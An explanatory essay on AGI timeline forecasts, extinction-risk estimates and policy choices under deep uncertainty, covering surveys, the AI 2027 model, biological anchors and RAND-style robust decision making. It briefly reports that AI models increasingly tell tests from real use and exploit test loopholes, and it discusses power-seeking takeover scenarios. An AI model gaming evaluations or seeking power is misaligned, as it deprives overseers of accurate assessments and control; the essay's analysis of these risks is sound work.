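In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists when most of them would agree that a particular kind of AI system exists. The system must be commercially available and beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, people who publish at AI conferences forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human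 workers. The forecasting site Metaculus requires the first general AI system to pass a fixed list of tests, one of which involves robotics.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

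| Forecasters | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026 | Beats top professionals at non-physical work | The panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Passes a list of tests | None | About 2033 |
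| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Not clearly stated | Mid-2028 |

The median year of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The same experts gave 2065 as the year by which the conditional chance reaches 75%, so the overall chance passes 50% around 2057.

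The condition on Kokotajlo's forecast is less clear. In August the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its forecasts since then are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

Later in 2026, several forecasters moved their forecasts to much earlier dates after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the reaction in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which he presents as lower than the AI Futures Project's figure. He also thinks some people are overreacting, and asks why they needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months.

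### Seventy years from a change of wording

AI Impacts also asked researchers about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2116, 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence.

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers and not necessarily in any one person's. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, but respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A likelier explanation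 is that people think of specific jobs, such as surgeon or plumber, when asked about "every occupation", and think more abstractly when asked about "every task".

Even when the definition of AGI stays the same, the framing of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, for example when survey respondents are asked for the chance of AGI by a given year instead of the year in which that chance reaches 50%.

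The survey can still be useful for measuring change. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence fell from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That fall is no larger than some framing effects, but both surveys used the same wording, so framing alone can't account for it. Researchers had changed their minds, and ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys.

Metaculus forecasters also moved their median date for AGI earlier, from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable, because someone who expects to raise the chance of early AGI next year already has a reason to raise it today. The earlier revisions therefore don't show that the true date must be earlier still. Anyone who extended the trend in 2023 would have been wrong about the next few years, since the median was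 still about 2033 in early 2026.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts of AGI's arrival from five kinds of expert. All the forecasts had shifted to earlier dates in recent years, and the review considered none of them especially reliable. A model could in principle be more reliable than a survey, because other people can inspect its assumptions one at a time.

### Biological anchors

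One family of models starts from the human brain, the only known system with general intelligence. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, extended Moore's law to find when computers would match it, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson instead asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years. Erdil recounts that extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away.

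Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy developed the brain-based approach into the most influential model of its time. It works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain performs, about 10^15 operations a second, with a very wide margin.
2. Use biology to suggest how much computation it might take to train an AI system of similar ability. These suggestions are the "anchors". The lowest is what one brain performs while growing up. The highest is what all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, about 10^41 operations. Others come from the size of the genome and from neural networks of roughly the brain's size.
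3. Give each anchor a weight, which produces a probability distribution over the computation required.
4. Forecast how much computation the largest training run can use each year, from spending, hardware prices and better algorithms.
5. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that a developer could afford by then.

The lowest anchor is about 10^24 operations, which assumes that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second over the roughly 10^9 seconds a person lives by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023 without producing human-level AI. Erdil takes this as evidence that our algorithms are still worse than the brain's in many areas.

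Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that newer trend data move central estimates to around 2030. The record of AI forecasts showed that her largest error was in estimating how fast algorithms improve.

That rate also affects how much the uncertainty about the brain matters. Suppose two people disagree by a factor of a million about the computation required. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, their dates differ by only six years. If spending stops growing and only hardware (1.5 times a year) and algorithms (3 times) improve, the gap is nine years. With Cotra's original estimate of 30% a year for algorithms, the gap would be 21 years. Fast growth makes the model less sensitive to its weakest input, though even at tenfold growth the range from the lowest anchor to the highest covers 17 years.

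A later model from Epoch AI estimates the required computation from scaling laws instead of biology. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a median date of 2036 for "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Those settings only extend past trends, and Epoch's staff don't present the result as their overall view.

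Both versions depend on the central assumption that enough computation and steadily improving algorithms will produce general intelligence. Someone who thinks current methods lack something essential has no reason to accept any of the dates.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that these dates were close to his co-author Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He adds that the team chose a specific story, though it is less likely to come true than a vague one, because it is more useful to argue about.

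The team published a timelines model alongside the scenario. Its simpler version extended METR's task horizon:

1. Start from the best model's horizon at an 80% success rate, about 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Choose the horizon at which AI would count as a superhuman coder.
3. Choose how long the next doubling will take, and whether later doublings take the same time or get shorter.
4. Allow for AI speeding up research along the way.
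5. Repeat the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from each author's range of guesses, and count how often each date comes up.

The third step was the most controversial. In many of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, the second takes four and a half, the third about four, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take only 50 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite a little over four years after the start.

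In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of this curve. One objection was that the starting point, which is the part METR had actually measured, hardly affects the result. The table shows why, using a target of 256 hours and a first doubling of five months, and leaving out the research speed-up:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
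| 15 minutes | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| About 1 second | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| About 1 millisecond | 30 | 150 months | 48 months |

With steady doublings, an AI system that can do only one-second tasks is four years further from the target than one that can do 15-minute tasks. On the accelerating curve, the difference is 11 months. So the forecast depended mostly on the assumption about acceleration, and very little on METR's data. titotal also objected that the curve, extended backwards, fitted METR's earlier measurements badly.

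The authors accepted some criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the accelerating curve. Lifland argued that an AI system able to do any task a person can, however long, has no finite horizon, so if such a system ever arrives, the curve must go to infinity on some date. He also argued that doubling the horizon should get easier, because a programmer who can run a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one.

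These are decent reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it had started by 2025 or that 10% per doubling is the right amount, and the date depends on both. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to see "huge weaknesses" in the method. It acknowledged that people disagree strongly about the acceleration, which leads to vastly different predictions, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

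The project's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that a revised model at the end of 2025 put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The April 2026 update moved the forecasts earlier, and the August update moved them slightly earlier again.

### How one input moves the date

The preferred measure in the August update is "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates for its three inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

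The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or 4.25 doublings, which is 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
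| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

None of these values is implausible. The value of 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The range of 1.04 to 1.2 comes from a METR study that METR believes was biased downwards, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. People disagree about how useful AI is to programmers today, and this disagreement alone moves the date by more than two and a half years. The uplift that an Automated Coder needs matters much less, although it sounds like the most speculative of the three inputs.

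The doubling time is also weakly supported. It comes largely from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. Taken literally, the gain doubled every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change in method. The project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

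The project also anchored its model in two other ways, with task horizons and with the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the methods aren't independent, because the same people chose the inputs to all of them and each method feeds into the same larger model of computing power and research. The forecasters concede that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced their choices, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

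### When AI speeds up its own development

A simple extrapolation would fail if AI began to make AI research much faster. The AI Futures Project's models include this effect, but its strength is another uncertain input. Exponential growth has a fixed rate, but with strong feedback, better AI raises the growth rate, which produces better AI sooner. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity that is growing, so that in theory the quantity reaches infinity on a particular date.

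Suppose some measure of AI ability starts at 1 with a growth rate of r a year. After t years, it stands at e^(rt) under exponential growth and 1/(1 − rt) under hyperbolic growth. The table gives the level after 1.8 years for three similar values of r:

| Initial growth rate | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 2.7 | 100 |

A 10% error in the growth rate barely affects the exponential forecast, but it changes the hyperbolic one by up to a factor of ten. The two curves are also hard to tell apart early on. With r = 0.50, they differ by only 4% after six months. Genewein and colleagues warn that under such growth, a median forecast may give a decision-maker very little information.

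No real process reaches infinity, so something would eventually slow the growth, but nobody knows when. One limit is the part of research that AI doesn't speed up. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it 20 times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.9 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The AI Futures Project made a similar correction in August, when it realised that its forecasting model left out the time needed to train new AI models with each improved method. The correction made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecasting model.

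Faster research may also fail to produce faster progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that if the remaining problems get harder, companies may need ever more automation just to maintain the old pace.

Evidence from 2026 indicates that the automation of AI research has risen sharply, but its effect on the pace of progress is unclear. Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but METR's October assessment suggested a rough doubling. Much of METR's evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the two findings conflict.

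In a runaway loop, the pace of progress would keep rising. A one-off doubling of the pace would cut the wait for a milestone from four years to two, a very large change for anyone planning around it, but growth would still be exponential, at a steady higher rate. A few months of data can't distinguish a single jump from a pace that keeps rising.

### Which signals are robust?

Sarma and colleagues' RAND report, most of which language models drafted, rates the signals that people use to judge how near AGI is:

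| Signal | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High |
| Capital investment | High |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low |

The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date, so the signals at the top of the list are less useful than they look. We can measure computing power quite well, but according to the report, it is necessary and not sufficient for ability.

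The "high" rating for investment is hard to reconcile with the feedback between forecasts and spending that the report warns about. Firms may also invest because they fear a rival will reach AGI first. The third rating has a similar problem, since surveys, markets and models all shift in response to the same new AI systems. Their agreement supports the claim that progress has surprised people in general, but it gives much less support to any particular date, so the low rating for specific dates seems right.

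### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

There is much less evidence for estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone than for estimating when AGI will arrive, since AGI is something companies are trying to build and researchers can partly measure. In their essay on existential risk, Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction from AI and argue that all of them fail.

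*Inductive* estimates come from past frequencies, as in insurance. Humanity has never gone extinct, and no other case is similar enough to supply a frequency. Even the species that humans wiped out, which people sometimes cite, are too different, because they didn't design and train humans the way humans design and train AI.

*Deductive* estimates come from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike larger than any on record because they understand orbits and can count smaller asteroids. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave or how societies will respond to it.

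*Subjective* estimates come from a forecaster's judgment. A record of accurate forecasts could justify them, but nobody can have one for extinction, and accuracy on elections or test scores may not carry over to it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these estimates are too unreliable for governments to base policy on.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives them some support. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

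Most of this gap comes from different views on what would happen after AGI arrives, not on whether it will arrive. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 75% chance of happening by 2100, and AI experts 87%. If extinction from AI requires AGI, the superforecasters' figures imply about a 0.5% chance of extinction once AGI exists, and the experts' about 3.4%, which is still a sevenfold difference. (These estimates are rough, because they combine medians from different questions, and only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom.) The experts' better record on AI test scores is evidence about how fast AI improves, so it does little to settle this disagreement.

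One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a forecaster can break the question into parts that people can argue about. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for an existential catastrophe by 2070, which includes humanity permanently losing control as well as dying out. He gave a probability to each of six steps, each assuming the ones before it:

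- It becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically: 65%.
- People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Building safe ones is much harder than building superficially attractive ones that seek power: 40%.
- Some of those systems seek power in high-impact ways: 65%.
- This grows until it disempowers humanity: 40%.
- The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these estimates come to about 5%. The list helps locate disagreements, but it doesn't supply the missing theory, because each number is still a judgment. The product is also sensitive to those judgments. Adding 15 percentage points to each of the first five estimates and raising the last to 100% gives 18%. A list like this can also understate the risk, because it covers only one route to catastrophe and each added step tends to lower the product.

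Another reply is that failing to justify an estimate of 3% doesn't justify an estimate of 0%. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about dates, that not knowing when AGI will come is different from knowing that it is far off. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts equally against a confident claim that the risk is negligible. Their case is strong against treating any single figure as a measurement, but weaker against someone who says only that the evidence doesn't rule out a few per cent.

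Some warnings can at least be checked soon. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said after METR's report that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. If a year passes without a takeover, that will count somewhat against his view. How strongly it counts will depend on the probability he gave a takeover and on whether companies slow down in the meantime, as he urged them to.

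### What if the argument itself is wrong?

A low estimate of a catastrophe is only as good as the reasoning behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that risk assessments usually report the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The overall chance also has to include the possibility that it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

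Suppose an analyst's argument gives a 1% chance of catastrophe, we are 80% confident in the argument, and we would put the chance at 20% if the argument is wrong. The total chance is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, and five sixths of that comes from the case in which the argument is wrong.

The effect is greatest for very small estimates. One of their examples was the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. If a safety argument puts the odds of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is seriously flawed, the possibility of a flaw matters far more than the stated odds. Even if the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the total chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure.

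Model uncertainty moves an estimate towards what we would believe without the argument, so it can lower the estimate as well as raise it. If the analyst had said 50% instead of 1%, the same calculation would have lowered the figure to 44%.

Forecasters of AGI make this kind of correction too, usually by feel. The original *AI 2027* model implied a superhuman coder by December 2028, but Lifland says he chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. His colleague Brendan Halstead cut the August model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance of nearly 90% by 2035 to 80%. He would get the same results by giving the model an 80% chance of being right and, if it is wrong, assuming a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and 40% by 2035.

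Erdil's brain-based estimate shows how easily the fallback can go unnoticed. He assumed that the computation needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's is equally likely to be at any order of magnitude between what developers have already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and 10^45. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers 3 of those 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI. He then halved this to 10% as an illustrative allowance for model uncertainty. Halving amounts to trusting the model at 50% and giving human-level AI no chance at all if the model is wrong. With a 10% chance in that case, the answer would be 15%. (He thought the true figure was well above 10% for other reasons.)

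The formula therefore needs a fallback estimate that the argument can't supply. For the analyst's 1% estimate, a fallback of 2% instead of 20% lowers the total from 4.8% to 1.2%. No past frequency or theory suggests a fallback for extinction, so people can agree on every step of an argument and still reach very different totals. Suppose a superforecaster and an AI expert both accept an argument that puts the risk at 0.2%, and both trust it at 90%. If the superforecaster's fallback is 2% and the expert's is 28%, their totals are 0.38% and 3%, the tournament's two medians. If better evidence raised their trust in the argument to 99%, the totals would be 0.22% and 0.48%, which would remove most of the disagreement.

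## How should one decide when no forecast can be trusted?

Governments and companies often can't wait for a trustworthy forecast, because carrying on as before is also a decision. In 2023 two writers argued over what to do about AI without such a forecast.

### Does ignorance favour carrying on?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Cowen (2023) points out that nobody foresaw the effects of printing when it began, and he thinks nobody can foresee AI's. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including human extinction, as a distant possibility, and he concludes that we should "take the plunge".

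Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this argument amounts to saying that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but that would be no reason to relax. Listing a hundred things they might do and giving "they kill everyone" a 1% chance wouldn't help, because a different list would give a different figure. Past cases also give conflicting estimates for AI. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species arose from one of our ancestors, and says that it wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

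Alexander is right that "we have no idea, therefore AI is safe" is a bad argument. "We have no idea, therefore stop" is just as bad, because ignorance doesn't make a halt safe either. He says his own estimate, a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, comes from thinking about the question a lot rather than from ignorance.

He doesn't answer Cowen's better argument, which is that the world will change even without AI. Cowen expects the long period of American dominance and slow technological change to end anyway, so a country that rejected AI would face the upheaval without the benefits. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that halting AI would preserve the present. But it doesn't settle how fast to go, and it relies on forecasts. Cowen expects China to catch up if America waits, and international cooperation to fail. He also expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably,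 which someone who really had no idea how AI would turn out couldn't claim.

### Three rules that give three answers

To choose a policy, we need to compare what each one would lead to in each possible future. Suppose a government has three AI policies to choose from and considers three futures. The table gives the value of each result on an arbitrary scale (all numbers here are invented):

| Policy | AI stalls | AI is powerful and easy to control | AI is powerful and hard to control |
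|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 100 | −100 |
| Go in stages, with tests before each | 5 | 60 | −30 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Expected value* weights each result by its probability and adds them up. If the three futures have chances of 30%, 60% and 10%, going at full speed scores 3 + 60 − 10 = 53, going in stages scores 34.5, and halting scores 0. By this rule, the government should go at full speed.

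Under the *worst-case* rule, the government compares only the lowest number in each row and chooses the policy for which that number is highest. The lowest numbers are −100, −30 and 0, so it should halt.

*Minimax regret* compares each result with the best that any policy could have achieved in the same future. The gap is the regret, and the rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

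| Policy | AI stalls | Easy to control | Hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Go in stages | 5 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Halt | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

By this rule, the government should go in stages.

All three rules have drawbacks. Expected value requires probabilities that nobody trusts. The worst-case rule would select a halt even if the chance of uncontrollable AI were one in a billion. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the other options is selected. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of defences, worth 90 if AI is hard to control and −50 otherwise. Its largest regret is 150, so it is not chosen. But adding it raises the largest regret of going in stages to 120, while that of a halt stays at 100, so the rule now selects a halt instead of going in stages.

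The numbers in the table can matter more than the choice of rule. Cowen would object to the zeros for a halt, since another country might build the dangerous AI anyway. If that made a halt worth −60 in the third future, someone using the worst-case rule would also choose to go in stages.

### Testing a plan against hundreds of futures

Most real decisions involve many possible policies and futures. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, uses computers to search through them. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

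The usual approach is to forecast the future and then find the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe an alternative for deep uncertainty that doesn't start from a best estimate of the future. It works roughly like this:

1. The people responsible agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts take a proposed plan and run a computer model of it hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
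3. They look for the conditions that separate the runs in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.

*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) describes how Lima, the capital of Peru, tried this on its water supply. The city has nearly ten million people and gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility had drawn up a list of 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, costing $2.7 billion in total. The utility based the plan on past river flows and a forecast that demand would rise from 855 million to 1,125 million cubic metres a year by 2040. But nobody knew how fast the city would grow or whether climate change would bring more rain or less.

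The team modelled 300 combinations of demand and river flow, with demand as high as 1,800 million cubic metres. It called the supply reliable if the city could meet at least 90% of demand 90% of the time. Without new projects, the supply would become unreliable once demand passed about 920 million cubic metres. With all the new projects, it would be reliable in many of the combinations, but not in those where river flow fell a lot or demand far exceeded the forecast.

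Ten of the projects gave the same reliability as the full list for 25% less, a saving of over $600 million. One of the rejected projects reduced the supply in dry futures, because it took water from the same river as a more effective treatment plant. The utility could drop the rejected projects without knowing how likely each future was, because they didn't make the difference between success and failure in any future.

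The choice between ten projects and six was harder. Six, costing $1.24 billion, would be enough if demand matched the forecast and river flows did not fall. The other four would cost about $590 million more and help only if conditions were somewhat worse. To decide whether to build them straight away, the utility would have needed some idea of how likely those conditions were.

The study also compared only the projects on the utility's list and left out measures to reduce demand, which may be cheaper than some of those projects. A plan that looks robust in the study may therefore not be the best one available. The result also comes from a model, and nobody will know until 2040 whether Lima invested enough.

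### Deciding later

The team postponed deciding between six projects and ten. An adaptive plan starts with measures that are useful in every future, and sets out in advance what to monitor and which observations should trigger the next step.

For Lima, three projects costing $794 million were part of the best plan in every case where a plan could succeed, so the utility could start on them at once. If two difficult projects, one involving a tunnel, proved feasible, the utility should build them next along with a reservoir; otherwise, it should build three other projects. It could later decide whether it needed the last four by monitoring demand and river flows. In the worst futures, no combination of projects would be enough, and the city would have to use less water. Triggers also need testing, and the World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) examined those in the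 utility's drought management plan.

Waiting can save a lot of money. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance Lima will need the last four projects. Building them now costs $590 million, while building them only if they are needed costs $236 million on average. That saving assumes the utility learns that it needs them early enough to build them. If the projects take ten years to build and the shortage becomes predictable only five years ahead, waiting could mean five years of shortages.

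Waiting helps only if the choice stays open. An AI company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it after discovering a danger. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can no longer withdraw the model. So when a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it has a reason to keep the weights private for a while, even if it thinks the model is probably safe.

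### Four scenarios for AI in 2030

Nobody has a model of AI's effects on society that is as good as Lima's model of its rivers and pipes. In such cases, planners often write a few contrasting scenarios and ask how their plans would do in each. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

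| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful work as an assistant on a computer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above the human level | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

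The report calls all four paths plausible and doesn't give them probabilities. Earlier technologies have followed each of these paths, but the parallels don't help us tell which one AI is on.

Scenarios also go out of date. In the first one, AI's abilities stay largely unchanged after 2025. The steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 counts against this. Progress may still stall before 2030, but at a higher level than the scenario describes, so planners should rewrite it.

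A policy that works in all four scenarios is easier to defend than one that works in only one. Sarma and colleagues recommend that, regardless of when AGI arrives, governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems themselves and set up forums for international coordination. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, may also be worthwhile in all four scenarios. Even Cowen supports it and has funded some.

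These measures don't settle the most contested question, which is whether to slow AI down. If governments act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be seriously harmed first. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". A common argument for acting early is that too little preparation would do more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues reply that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending, and that the harm from bad regulation is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

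### Will a trigger go off in time?

An adaptive policy could avoid some of this dispute by tying stronger measures to what AI can actually do. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make governments revise plans based on a late arrival of AGI: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research.

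They don't want these signs to trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy. The right response also depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate. But a trigger that leads only to a review is easy to ignore. A government could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens during the review. For example, it could bar a company from releasing the model until the review ends.

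A trigger is also useless if nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. For the automation of research, the nearest public figure is the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads". That isn't quite the same quantity, and it comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Even with a good measurement, the trigger has to go off early enough for people to respond. Suppose a government needs a year to introduce a safeguard, and wants it in place when AI's task horizon reaches 160 hours, or four working weeks. METR's three doubling times imply very different triggers:

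| Doubling time of the task horizon | Growth in one year | Horizon at which the trigger must go off |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 23 hours |
| 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 9 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so at the fastest rate the government would already have been late. At the other two rates, it would have struggled to tell when to act, because METR's tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A government that uses triggers therefore needs a forecast of how fast AI is improving. That rate is easier to forecast than the date of AGI, but an error can still make the trigger useless.

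AI companies also set triggers for action. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Many such commitments have an "if-then" form, in which the company will add certain protections if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies acted on the upper end of the range of possible risks. They released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

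Adding safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a danger is sensible if the safeguards impose little burden, but it becomes less useful if tests can never rule the danger out, because every new model then triggers the same safeguards. Tests can also miss a real danger. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Most commitments to add these safeguards are voluntary, and a company that would have to delay a valuable product has a reason to choose a lenient test.

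### Do these methods contain hidden forecasts?

One objection to all these methods is that choosing which futures to consider already involves rough probabilities. The Lima team tested demand of up to 1,800 million cubic metres a year, but not 5,000 million, presumably because it thought that too unlikely to matter. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But they don't prepare for Alexander's starship, and that must be because they consider it far less likely.

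The objection is correct, but these judgments can be much less precise than a forecast. In the table of three policies, full speed has a higher expected value than a halt as long as powerful AI is at least as likely to be easy to control as it is to be hard to control. It is enough to rank those two futures by likelihood, without estimating the chance that AI stalls.

To choose among all three policies, the government needs a little more. If AI has a 30% chance of stalling, the best policy by expected value depends on the chance that AI is powerful and hard to control:

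- Below 27%, full speed is best.
- Between 27% and 48%, going in stages is best.
- Above 48%, a halt is best.

If the best choice changes when the chance passes 27%, a government that knows the chance is below 20% can already choose and has no reason to pay for a better forecast. If it knows only that the chance is between 20% and 40%, even a poor forecast could change its choice, provided the forecast contains some real information about whether the chance is above or below 27%.

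Larger stakes lower these thresholds. Suppose uncontrollable AI would be a hundred times worse than in the table, with a value of −10,000 at full speed and −3,000 in stages. Full speed is then best only if the chance of uncontrollable AI is below about 0.4%, and a halt is best if it is above about 1.4%. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If we use these figures as the chance of uncontrollable AI, full speed is best at the superforecasters' estimate and a halt is best at the experts'.

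Here it may be more useful to improve the policy than the forecast. Suppose engineers find safeguards for going in stages that limit its loss to −300 without reducing its benefits. Going in stages is then the best policy if the risk is anywhere between about 0.3% and 12%, so the superforecaster and the expert should both choose it, even though they still disagree about the risk.
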